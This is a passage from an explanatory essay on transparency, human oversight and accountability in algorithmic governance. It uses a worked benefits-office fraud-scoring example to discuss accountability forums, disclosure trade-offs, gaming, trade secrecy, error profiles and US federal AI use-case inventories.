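# Transparency, human oversight and accountability in algorithmic governance

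## What transparency, human oversight and accountability mean

Governments and companies use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment, and whom the police visit. Laws and policies on these systems rely on two safeguards, transparency and human oversight. Transparency means that an organisation makes information about the system available. Human oversight means that a person checks what the system produces, or a body examines the system as a whole. Lawmakers commonly expect both to lead to accountability, which means that somebody has to answer for the results and may face consequences if they are bad.

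Officials often say that they expect transparency and oversight to produce accountability. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) is a template in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools, and its guidance says that transparency "enables public scrutiny and greater accountability". The European Commission (2025) describes an international treaty on AI as mandating "transparency and oversight to ensure accountability and responsibility". The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind that treaty, put transparency and oversight in one article and accountability and responsibility in the next. The Commission links the two pairs with the word "ensure", but whether transparency and oversight do ensure accountability and responsibility is an empirical question.

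Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims in a month. Software scores each one for the risk of fraud and flags the 500 with the highest scores. An official opens every flagged claim and either pays it or stops it, and the office pays the other 9,500 without further checks. If 200 claims are fraudulent and 150 of those are flagged, then 350 honest people are also flagged, and the office pays 50 fraudulent claims without checking them.

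### Governing by algorithms and governing algorithms

The phrase "algorithmic governance" has two senses. The first is governance by algorithms, which Latzer and Just (2020), in *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, describe as steering through software, along with its effects on individuals and society. This happens at the office when a score determines which claimants wait for their money. The second is governance of algorithms, which covers the policies and practices people use to try to shape and control the software, such as a law that makes the office describe its scoring tool in public, or a rule that no payment stops until an official has looked at the claim.

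In *Algorithmic governance*, Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) use the title term only for governing by algorithms. They list allocating social benefits and fighting fraud among the purposes for which authorities score citizens. They note that the algorithms sometimes use small data sets and do not learn. This matters when deciding which systems a rule should cover, because a fixed table of points can stop someone's benefit just as a neural network can.

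### Accountability needs a forum

"Accountability" is the hardest of these words to define. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) credits this definition with shaping the recent literature on algorithms.

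If the office stops a woman's payment by mistake, the actor who owes an account might be the official who stopped it, the office, the minister in charge or the firm that supplied the software. The forum is whoever is owed the account, such as a tribunal, a parliamentary committee, an ombudsman, an auditor or even a journalist. The office must feel obliged, legally or informally, to come forward. It must give the forum reasons for what it did, so a press release addressed to nobody in particular is not enough. The forum must be able to question the office and reach a verdict, and the office must face possible consequences.

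An office may have to account for a single decision or for its broader choices about a tool. A tribunal will ask why the office stopped this payment, while a parliamentary committee may ask why the office bought the tool, or why it flags 500 claims and not 100. Different people will be able to answer these questions. *Computer Says No* (2021) draws on a review by the researcher Wieringa, who found that several actors owe explanations for an algorithmic system at different stages of its life.

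The definition does not guarantee the woman herself a part. Bovens recognises accounts that agencies give directly to clients and citizens, but a regulator and an office can also settle a matter between themselves. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party, alongside regulators and the developers or operators of a system, with courts often arbitrating. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* goes further and argues that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum.

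Answerability is the duty to explain and justify. A sanction is a consequence that follows judgment, such as a fine, compensation, a dismissal or an order to switch the tool off. U4, a resource centre on corruption, treats answerability and sanctions as two levels of accountability. It is easy to have answerability without sanctions. For example, the office's director might fully answer every question in a closed committee session but face no sanction, because the committee has no power over her budget, her job or her software, and nobody else takes the matter up.

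Bovens would not yet call this accountability, though some scholars would. For him, the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". A forum that could punish the office but instead approves its work has therefore still held it to account. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but often secure redress. Consequences can also be indirect, as when an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency.

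Bovens counts even the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence, and by that standard almost any public hearing would pass. When an organisation is said to have been accountable for an algorithm, it is therefore worth asking how severe the consequence was and who bore it.

### Kinds of transparency

Transparency means that information about a system, its use or a single decision is available to a stated audience. An organisation can be transparent about one of these but not the others.

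| What the information is about | At the benefits office | What somebody could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Software scores every claim for fraud risk | Ask further questions |
| How it works | The data it uses and the cut-off for a flag | Look for unlawful or irrelevant factors |
| How it performs | 350 of the 500 flagged claims were honest | Argue about whether the office should use it |
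| Why it decided one case | This claim scored high because of two recent changes of address | Correct a wrong fact, or appeal |

Transparency depends on who receives the information as much as on what is disclosed. The claimant mostly needs the reason for her own flag. The official who reviews her claim needs that reason too, and would benefit from knowing that most flags are false alarms. A regulator needs performance figures and enough access to test them. The wider public may want only a plain account of what the tool is for. The UK template reflects these differences. Its first tier describes the tool in a few sentences for general readers, and its second tier gives more detail, meant for journalists, civil society organisations and other public bodies.

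Whether a system is transparent depends on the audience, and information that suits one audience can do damage if disclosed to another. The UK Government warns that too much detail about a fraud tool could help a malicious user avoid triggering it, and advises public bodies to be careful when describing technical design and data. This is a reason to keep the tool's exact cut-off off a website, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an auditor.

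Bovens regards open government as a prerequisite for accountability, because forums need information, but not as a form of accountability. An office's web page can have thousands of readers but no forum if none of them has the task of questioning the office or the power to make it reply.

### Kinds of human oversight

"Human oversight" covers two different activities. In case review, a person checks or can override an algorithm's output in an individual case. In institutional oversight, a body examines the whole system and can require changes or decide whether anyone may use it. Writers on AI often describe the human's position in relation to a loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in to handle exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

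Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the spatial image obscures more than it explains. They ask instead what would happen if the human did nothing. If no decision would come out, the human is a gate. If the decision would go ahead anyway, the human is a switch, able to change the result but not needed for it. The benefits office uses a gate, because only an official can stop a flagged claim. It could have used a switch, with software that suspends flagged payments automatically and an official who may restore them. An inattentive official would hold up every decision under the first arrangement but let every suspension stand under the second.

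The difference between a gate and a switch matters legally. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux report that many readers take it to require a gate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In their view, this means a switch in the hands of a person who is prepared and able to intervene effectively. Neither a gate nor a switch is worth much by itself. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate even when it becomes routine, and the person signing off still needs information, ability and authority.

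Case review can also happen later, on appeal, when a claimant asks someone to look again at a decision that has usually taken effect. Officials who check claims before the decision see the 500 that were flagged, while appeal bodies see only the cases of people who complain. In Bovens's scheme, an independent tribunal is a forum, but the official who checks a flagged claim before the decision is on the actor's side, because she works for the office and helps to make the decision. Even if her check is excellent, it is part of the conduct that the office has to account for.

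Reviewing individual cases, whether flagged claims or appeals, doesn't show how the system performs overall. If the software flags people from one district twice as often as it should, no single file will show it. Reviewers also won't see the 50 frauds among the 9,500 claims that the office simply paid. Finding such patterns takes aggregate figures, and somebody needs the authority to act on them.

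Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers: people who correct individual outputs in real time, people who watch the system over many cases and redesign or retrain it, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. Some of these overseers may be the system's developers, so oversight of a whole system, unlike an inspection by an outside body, can take place entirely inside the organisation that runs it.

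Ben Green (2021) wants institutional oversight to replace case review as the central way of regulating government algorithms. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human review it plans would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. This can count as accountability in Bovens's sense, even though he calls accountability retrospective, because the agency must explain itself to a forum that can refuse approval, and he counts a forum's veto as a consequence. The agency accounts for its choice of the algorithm before applying it to any claims.

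### Four links

The assumption that transparency and oversight produce accountability bundles together several claims, and each can fail separately.

Transparency is supposed to lead to accountability. For example, the benefits office publishes its figure of 350 false alarms, someone takes it to a forum, and the forum acts. Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, doubts that this happens automatically, and separates "clear" from "opaque" transparency to ask what each kind leads to.

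Case review is also supposed to lead to accountability, since a forum can question the official who signed the decision. The signature may equally let the office blame that official. Experiments and field studies have tested the separate question of how many errors reviewers catch.

Transparency might also improve the review itself. An official who knows why the software flagged a claim, and how often such flags are wrong, will probably check the claim better. Gaube and colleagues are sensibly cautious, saying only that such information "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight.

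Accountability can also affect transparency and human oversight. An office that expects an audit has an incentive to keep logs and record the grounds for its decisions, and *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes that any record-keeping can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. Being held accountable can also distort decisions. An official who could be reprimanded for paying a fraudulent claim, but not for stopping an honest one, will tend to stop both.

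### Better decisions and more accountability are different outcomes

Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, traces part of the confusion in this field to two uses of the word "accountability". Some writers, particularly in the United States, treat accountability as a virtue, so that an "accountable" agency is one that behaves well. In this sense, an agency that makes better decisions is almost by definition more accountable. Others treat accountability as a mechanism, the relationship between actor and forum, so whether it affects anyone's behaviour is an empirical question.

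Suppose the officials at the benefits office stop all 150 fraudulent claims in the flagged pile but also wrongly stop 70 of the 350 honest ones. The office notices and rewrites its checklist. The next month the officials wrongly stop only 20, so 50 fewer people lose money they were due. Nobody outside the office knew of the problem or asked about it, so the office is no more accountable than before.

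Now suppose that the office notices nothing and an ombudsman takes up the 70 complaints. He questions the director and finds against her, and the office repays everybody. This meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability. But unless the office also changes how it works, its officials will probably stop about as many honest claims the following month.

The two outcomes may well be connected. Bovens expects that the prospect of sanctions can push agencies to look for better ways of working, and that a forum's findings can teach other agencies what to avoid. But he also reports a worry that some scholars call the accountability trap, in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at meeting their forum's requirements but not necessarily at their jobs. He adds that people under scrutiny have to feel fairly safe if they are to learn and not merely defend themselves, and that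 this balance has proved very hard to strike.

Accountability also covers questions that counting errors can't settle. If the office flagged 1,000 claims, it might catch more of the 50 missed frauds, but it would also put several hundred more honest people under suspicion. Someone has to justify that trade-off, and the people it harms may want a say in whether the justification is good enough.

Evidence therefore has to match the claim it is meant to support. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, namely whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An experiment in which reviewers catch more of an algorithm's mistakes is evidence of that kind, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have been held accountable for the mistakes they missed. A court order against the benefits office would be evidence of accountability, but a researcher would still have to count the honest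 claims the office stopped before and after the order to learn whether its decisions improved.

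## How publishing information can lead to consequences, and where it fails to

Suppose the benefits office publishes a report admitting that 350 of last month's 500 flags were on honest people, and that it could have cheaply avoided many of those 350. Five things have to happen for the report to lead to a consequence for the office. The office has to publish the information, the information has to reach a forum such as an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee, and somebody there has to understand it. The information also has to support a judgment that the office did wrong. Finally, the forum, or somebody it can persuade, has to impose a sanction.

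Each step matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so the chance of completing every step is a product of conditional probabilities: the chance that the office publishes, times the chance that the information reaches a forum if it does, and so on. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Publication | Reach | Understanding | Judgment | Sanction | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
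| Every step fairly likely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Same, with perfect publication | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Sanctions unlikely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Same, with perfect publication | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.034 |

If each step has a 70% chance of succeeding, the office has about a one in six chance of facing a sanction. Perfect publication would raise the overall chance of a sanction by 43% in relative terms, however likely the sanction step is, so the absolute gain is small when that step is unlikely. Giving the forum enough power to raise the probability of the sanction step from 0.1 to 0.7 would multiply the overall chance by seven.

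The arithmetic also assumes that a reformer can improve one step without affecting the others. If the office replaces its two-page report with a spreadsheet of 100,000 rows, it publishes more information, but fewer people will understand it. In the top half of the table, perfect publication does more harm than good if it lowers the value for the understanding step below 0.49.

Publication may be more effective than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the same report may reach several forums. If three forums each had an independent 0.24 chance of imposing a sanction after publication, the chance that at least one did so would be 0.56, or 0.39 overall when publication itself has a 0.7 chance. Independence is a generous assumption, because none of the three can use a spreadsheet they can't understand. Second, the office may fix its software to avoid a sanction, which benefits honest claimants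 even though no sanction is imposed. How much the office fears a sanction will depend partly on how likely one is.

### Who reads what an office publishes

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, argued in 2014 that most citizens lack the skills, time or energy to evaluate data about public institutions, so transparency gives them only an illusion of openness. *Accountability and Transparency*, a reply to his article, agrees, based on the UK government's transparency programme. But it may be enough for one competent journalist or campaigner to read the data and know who can act on it. *Transparent to whom* puts the requirement better, concluding that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without "a critical audience".

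What the office publishes matters too. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, the political scientist Jonathan Fox calls transparency "opaque" when the information is unreliable or doesn't show how an institution really behaves. "Clear" transparency gives reliable information about performance, including who is responsible for what and where the money goes. He also distinguishes "soft" accountability, which means having to answer for one's actions, from "hard" accountability, which adds sanctions or compensation. A page saying that the benefits office "uses advanced analytics responsibly" is opaque and gives a forum almost nothing to ask about. The figure of 350 false alarms is clear, and a forum can use it to make the director answer questions.

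Fox concludes that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. A forum does need information about what it judges, but that information doesn't always have to be public, because an inspector, for example, may be able to demand the office's files.

Publicity works partly through shame, and Fox points out that the shameless may not be vulnerable to it. In the United States, disclosing toxic emissions and disclosing farm subsidies had very different results. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory. The law didn't require them to cut those releases, but reported releases fell sharply over the following decade. Factories have neighbours, customers and shareholders who can punish them for bad publicity. Reported releases may also fall because a firm counts differently, so the real improvement could be smaller.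 With farm subsidies, campaigners put the names of recipients and the amounts online, which showed that large farms collected most of the money, but Congress kept paying them. The recipients had broken no rule, and the legislators who could have cut the payments had farmers among their voters.

In *Rethinking 'What Counts' as Accountability*, published in 2023, Fox was still looking for "missing links in the causal chain" between transparency and accountability.

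### Twins, matching parts or an awkward couple

The political scientist Christopher Hood (2010) described three views of how transparency and accountability relate. In the first, they are Siamese twins and can hardly be distinguished. In the second, they are matching parts, which are separate but need each other to produce good government. In the third, they are an awkward couple, in which more of one may not bring more of the other and the two may even conflict. In *Accountability and transparency in English local government*, Ferry, Eckersley and Zakaria use his scheme to explain what happened when central government changed how it checked on English councils.

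The Audit Commission, a public body, used to audit councils and oversee a top-down system for assessing their performance. The government abolished it and required councils to publish datasets online so that "armchair auditors" among the public could do the scrutiny. Checks on whether councils kept to their budgets stayed top-down, under the National Audit Office, but publication replaced professional assessment of service quality. Ferry and colleagues argue that this moved transparency and accountability from "matching parts" towards an "awkward couple", and that councils could end up less accountable than before. In terms of the five steps, the government improved publication but removed a reader who was paid to understand and judge the figures. Ferry and colleagues worked from policy documents, so their argument concerns the reform's design, and they did not measure its effect on services.

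Hood also explained why people disagree about the relationship between transparency and accountability. Those who think officials answer to their superiors want information to go to whoever needs to know it. Egalitarians think officials answer to the community, and they presume that everything should be open. Individualists would rather hold a service provider to a contract or switch providers, and they give weight to privacy and commercial confidentiality. Fatalists expect no reliable pattern. So a minister and a claimants' group could agree on the facts about the benefits office and still disagree about whether it should publish more.

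Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency, and most of them describe a break somewhere in the chain:

- People may see a problem but have no power to act on it.
- They may see a system without understanding it.
- Some systems are so complex that even their builders can't fully explain them.
- The system may have changed by the time anyone looks.
- An organisation can hide the important facts in a mass of trivial ones.
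- Professionals can protect their own position by controlling what outsiders see.
- The ideal assumes individuals who will find the information, interpret it and act on it.
- Disclosure can harm the people it exposes.
- It doesn't necessarily build trust.
- Debates about it can shrink to a false choice between total secrecy and total openness.

A reformer can use the list to look for failures, but it does not cover how often each one occurs or how much it matters. For the benefits office, the assumption about individuals is probably the most serious, because people whose payments have just stopped have little time to study error rates.

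### When visible decisions become worse decisions

Publication can also change how officials behave before any forum gets involved. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that when an employer worries about how hard an employee works, more information about the employee never hurts the employer. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studied an expert employee who cares about seeming able and whose pay can't depend on results. He found that seeing the consequences of the expert's decisions always helps the employer, but seeing the decisions themselves can do harm.

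His simplest example applies easily to the benefits office. Suppose officials must decide 80 difficult claims, of which 40 are fraudulent. Half the officials are good at the job, but nobody, including the officials themselves, knows which half. Good officials always see signs of fraud in a fraudulent claim, but they also think they see them in an honest claim half the time. The weaker officials see signs of fraud half the time, whether or not the claim is honest.

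| | Signs of fraud in fraudulent claims | Signs of fraud in honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Good officials | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Weaker officials | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If they all stop the claims that look fraudulent and pay the others, they stop 30 of the 40 frauds and pay 20 of the 40 honest claimants, so 50 of the 80 decisions are right.

Now suppose the manager sees every decision and later learns whether each claim was honest. If an official paid a fraudulent claim, she concludes that the official is weaker, because a good one would never do so. If the official stopped a fraudulent claim, she puts the chance that the official is good at two-thirds. If the claim was honest, she learns nothing about the official from the decision, and the chance stays at one half.

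If an official sees no signs of fraud in a claim, he ought to pay it, because two-thirds of such claims are honest. If he pays, the manager will on average think there is a one-third chance that he is good (two-thirds of one half, plus one-third of zero). If he stops the claim, the average is five-ninths (two-thirds of one half, plus one-third of two-thirds). An official who cares about his reputation will therefore stop it.

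Every official can do this sum, so they can't all go on following what they see. The likely result is that they stop everything. They then get 40 decisions right instead of 50, all 40 honest claimants lose their money, and the manager can no longer tell good officials from weak ones. (The model also permits an office where everybody always pays, which wastes what officials see just as thoroughly.)

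Suppose instead that the manager learns only whether each decision was right, not whether the official stopped or paid. Good officials are right more often, so being right improves an official's reputation. An official is most likely to be right if he acts on what he sees, so he does, and the office is back to 50.

Visible decisions do harm only under certain conditions. In this example, where fraud and honesty are equally common, officials will keep following what they see if

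*(chance that an official sees signs of fraud in an honest claim ÷ chance that an official sees them in a fraudulent claim) ≤ (good officials' advantage on honest claims ÷ good officials' advantage on fraudulent claims).*

The left side is 0.5 divided by 0.75, or two-thirds. The right side is zero, because good officials have no advantage on honest claims. If good officials misread only 5 of their 20 honest claims instead of 10, both sides equal one half and the problem disappears. Showing the manager each decision would then clearly help, because officials would decide just as well and she would learn more about them. Officials risk conforming when one choice is much better evidence of talent than the other.

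Prat also shows that officials are less tempted to conform when their failures are likely to come to light. The benefits office should worry about this because a fraud it paid may surface in an audit, but an honest claimant whose payment stops may give up, leaving the mistake undiscovered. Prat's analysis favours publishing results before, or at least together with, the decisions that led to them. He notes that the thirty or more countries with open government codes all allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding, which shows that lawmakers share his worry but doesn't prove it correct.

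His evidence from practice is thin. An earlier study had found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though pension fund investors questioned their managers much more closely about strategy. That fits his model, but also other explanations. His model also leaves out effort. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, a later paper on committees, points out that in the original models of this kind, people work harder the more their superiors see. In its own model, members stick to their first opinion when outsiders can watch both the discussion and the vote, even where the discussion should have changed their minds. Visibility has drawbacks in both models, but the mistakes people make depend on what the audience takes as a sign of ability.

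### The argument from gaming

Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that the people they make decisions about would game the system or that competitors would copy it. New York City gives both reasons for not telling parents how its school admissions lottery combines priority rules with random numbers.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as behaviour that wins people a favourable decision they don't deserve. Not every response to disclosure is gaming. Suppose the benefits office reveals that two recent changes of address raise a claimant's score. A fraudster who keeps using an old address to avoid a flag is gaming the system. But if a claimant discovers that the office recorded one move twice and has the record corrected, the system becomes more accurate. In hiring, an applicant who learns that the job requires a certain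 software package might take a course in it and become better qualified.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold. The measure must be a loose enough proxy for what the organisation cares about. The disclosure must concern something people can change. Changing it must be worthwhile for them. And the change must improve their result without making them more deserving of it.

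This leaves a lot that an organisation can safely disclose. Applicants cannot change their age, the training data or the objective that the designers chose. Accurate measures are also usually hard to game. An NGO that looks for commitment to community service could require five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, which few uncommitted people would do just to get the job. Many would do ten hours in total, but that would be a poor measure of commitment even before it was disclosed. Some accurate measures do fail once people learn about them. If the police identify gang members by watching who enters a secret hideout, the measure may be nearly perfect until the gang finds out and moves.

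By these standards, the benefits office has a good case for withholding the exact factors and cut-offs its tool uses. Changes of address are only weakly linked to fraud, and a fraudster can easily avoid reporting one. The UK Government's warning about fraud tools therefore applies to these details, but it does not justify hiding how many honest people the tool flags, because a fraudster can do very little with that number.

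### The argument from trade secrets

A company that spends heavily on an algorithm may lose its reward if a rival can copy it for free. Secrecy protects the incentive to invest, which Cofone and Strandburg accept as a legitimate purpose. They reject a second justification, that secrecy prevents misappropriation, because disclosure required by law isn't theft.

The incentive argument is weak for much of the software governments use. If the benefits office built the software itself, taxpayers have already paid for it and there is no market to protect. If it commissioned a custom system, the contract price should already cover the development costs. The argument is stronger when the office buys a standard product that the supplier also sells elsewhere. Even then, the supplier may be able to recover its costs through patents, copyright or the advantage of being first to market.

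Trade secrecy also normally has limits, since rivals may invent the same thing independently or take a product apart to see how it works. Neither is easy with a decision system, because each claimant sees only her own result and the organisation keeps the data. A supplier could therefore be protected for much longer than its investment justifies. Buyers often can't tell how good a decision system is even after using it, so secrecy may reward suppliers for good marketing rather than quality.

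Some organisations also use the excuse that nobody could understand the algorithm anyway. Cofone and Strandburg answer that the organisation chose the algorithm, that a simpler one often performs nearly as well, and that people can examine the algorithm's training data, objective and errors without following every calculation.

### Using errors to decide when secrecy should give way

A forum that hears a plea for secrecy may struggle to judge it, because an organisation with a real secret and one hiding poor work will say much the same thing. Cofone and Strandburg treat government bodies as agents of the public, along with private firms in areas such as credit, housing and employment, where the law imposes duties towards the public. When nobody can see the quality of its work, an agent may cut corners or concentrate on preventing the errors that would embarrass it most. Amazon, for example,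 developed a CV-screening tool that systematically disadvantaged women. A company with plenty of good applicants loses little by rejecting some of them, so it has a weak incentive to notice which ones it rejects.

Their solution starts with the error profile, which shows how a system's errors are distributed across error types and groups of people. It reveals almost nothing about how the system works, so they would make it public in every important area and use it to decide how much more the organisation must disclose.

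| Error profile | What it suggests about the design | How strong the case for secrecy is |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either type, in every group | Probably nothing wrong | Gaming is usually unlikely. Trade secrecy has its best case here, though not for unlimited protection |
| Many errors of both types | A serious warning, which the organisation must explain | Very weak, since there is little worth copying and a changed outcome may well be a corrected error |
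| A moderate number, evenly spread | Perhaps a fair compromise on cost, perhaps too little effort | Sometimes good, but the organisation has to make it |
| A moderate number, skewed towards one type of error or one group | Self-serving or biased design, unless the organisation can justify the skew | Weak until the organisation has justified the skew |

A skew towards one kind of error can be justified. Criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, and it is probably worse to refuse food assistance to a hungry family than to give it to one that doesn't qualify. So a skew creates only a presumption in favour of more disclosure, and the organisation can rebut it with a good reason. But a designer whose system already gives out many undeserved benefits can't very convincingly object that disclosure might help people obtain them.

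Group figures matter because an average can hide large differences between groups. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system that is wrong about 10% of people overall, but wrong 3% of the time for one group and 35% for another. This is possible if the second group makes up about 22% of the people. Similar overall error rates can also hide differences in the kind of error each group faces. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but it was more likely to wrongly predict that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

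### Different disclosures for different audiences

Cofone and Strandburg regard disclosure to the public as the gold standard, but fraudsters and competitors are members of the public too, so they would match the information to the audience. At the benefits office this might mean:

- **The public** gets the error profile, the results for different groups, the purpose of the tool and a description of its data.
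- **An independent auditor or expert agency** gets the exact factors, the cut-off and the code, and reports its findings without revealing them.
- **A court** sees whatever a case requires, under an order that stops the parties from passing it on, or with only the judge looking.
- **Approved researchers** run certain tests in a controlled setting and take away only the results.

The office could also disclose information in stages, publishing the basic facts first and having to reveal more if those facts looked suspicious. This spares a well-run office most of the trouble, and a claimant's lawyer can cite the published facts when she asks for more.

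Intermediaries have their own problems. An auditor who depends on the office for her fees may be reluctant to upset it, and a government agency may be too lenient with another part of government. Cofone and Strandburg recommend expert agencies mainly for checking on private companies, and they call for attention to who funds auditors. They admit that no arrangement solves this problem completely. Few people also have the knowledge of both machine learning and benefits law that an auditor needs.

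### What the proposal would cost

Drawing up an error profile requires knowing which decisions were right. The benefits office can easily count its false alarms, but not the frauds among the 9,500 claims it pays without checking. Investigating a random 500 of these would double its workload. If 50 of the 9,500 were fraudulent, the office would find two or three on average, and about one time in fifteen it would find none. A reliable figure would take thousands of extra investigations, each intruding on someone who is almost certainly honest.

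Cofone and Strandburg reply that approximate figures are good enough for a first look, provided the organisation explains its method. They think an organisation that can't produce any profile has failed a minimum standard, and that policymakers might ban the algorithm. That seems fair for a national agency, but a small council that bought its tool will depend on the supplier, so Cofone and Strandburg would also require designers to supply the figures. Where nobody knows the right answers, they would compare results across groups instead.

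The choice of figure matters as much as its precision. In the benefits office's original month, the software was wrong about 400 of 10,000 claims, or 4%. It flagged 3.6% of honest claimants and missed 25% of frauds, and 70% of its flags were wrong. All these figures are accurate, but an office that may choose between them will presumably publish the 4%, so a disclosure rule has to specify which figures to publish.

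Comparisons between groups are harder still. Take two districts with 10,000 claims each.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 400 |
| Claims flagged | 250 | 1,000 |
| Flags that were right | 75 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Frauds caught | 75% | 75% |
| Honest claimants flagged | 175 of 9,900 (1.8%) | 700 of 9,600 (7.3%) |

The software is equally good at catching fraud in both districts, and a flag means the same thing in each. Yet an honest person in district B is four times as likely to be flagged, because fraud is more common there. This would happen even if the designers had been careful and impartial. Cofone and Strandburg call such disparities "highly suggestive" of a problem, which is too strong here. Their procedure is more reasonable, since it only requires the office to explain the disparity. The explanation may still be bad. The office may have recorded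 more fraud in district B because it had always looked harder there. Even if the figures are sound, somebody has to decide whether honest people in district B should bear so much of the burden.

Publishing a figure also gives an organisation a reason to make it look good, and Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers may do so while neglecting the errors that do the most damage. They are a little too confident, though, that error profiles can never help people game a system. A profile broken down into many small groups would show a fraudster where the software misses the most fraud. The sensible compromise is to publish figures for large groups and give auditors the finer ones.

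Their proposal is a legal and economic argument that has not been tested in a trial. It would make useful information more likely to come out, and its presumptions would help a forum reach a judgment when an organisation can't explain its errors. Beyond that, they acknowledge assuming that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability. Even the best-designed disclosure rule will not solve the problem if the ombudsman in the benefits case is too busy to read the error profile, or if the committee has no power over the office.

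## What government algorithm registers disclose

An algorithm register is a structured list, usually public, of the algorithmic systems an organisation uses. If a benefits office had to register its fraud-detection tool, an employee would fill in a form with the tool's name, purpose and supplier, and a central department would publish the form alongside those of other agencies. An ombudsman reading the entry would find only what the form required and what the office chose to write.

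### How a register works

The US federal inventory has some of the most detailed rules. A 2020 executive order, which Congress later backed with a statute, requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes the questionnaire and publishes the combined answers. Each agency describes its own systems and decides which uses are high-impact. Under OMB's current rules, a use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, such as those in law enforcement, but agency officials can decide that a particular use doesn't.

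Every entry has to cover some basics, and the category then determines what else the agency must report.

| Category the agency chooses | What it must add |
|---|---|
| High-impact, and already deployed | Testing, impact assessment, likely harms, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes, appeals and public consultation |
| Presumed high-impact, but the agency decided otherwise | A written reason for that decision |
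| Not high-impact | Nothing |

Agencies therefore have a reason to prefer the lower categories. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but exempted. For most of the 46, the department said the technology supported a decision but was not its principal basis.

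The benefits office could make the same argument about its fraud tool, because an official opens every flagged claim before stopping a payment. But the tool's score determines which 500 people are investigated. If the argument succeeded, the human check would exempt the office from telling the public whether claimants can appeal. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this problem: agencies had put only about half of their triage tools, which determine which cases get attention, in the high-impact category.

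Das and colleagues report that in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed. Outside readers can see when an answer is missing, but they usually can't tell when one is false. Research based on registers therefore measures what agencies wrote about their systems, which may differ from what the agencies did.

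### Following the same systems through three releases

Most studies of registers cover a single release. Das and colleagues compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases of the US inventory to find out what happened to each system's description from year to year. The inventory grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611 over those releases.

Linking entries was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers first linked entries with the same identifier or title. They then scored the remaining pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were, and used an algorithm to propose the best match for each entry. Finally, the first author checked the high-scoring pairs by hand and rejected false matches, such as one between a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and a "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

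Researchers found 1,332 links between entries from 2024 and 2025, and could follow 150 systems through all three years. About 800 entries from 2024 had no linked successor. Some of those systems had presumably ended, but others may only have changed their names.

The researchers compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, so that they would not mistake a question that no longer applied for an agency's failure to answer it. This made the comparison fair but sometimes very small. The question about how the agency procured the system was mandatory in both years for 548 linked uses, but the question about whether it had done an impact assessment was mandatory for only 26, and nine of those 26 answers disappeared.

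A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the old text. The researchers use the word because each release replaces the last without marking what changed. They describe three ways this happens, which they call redrawing, gating and overwriting.

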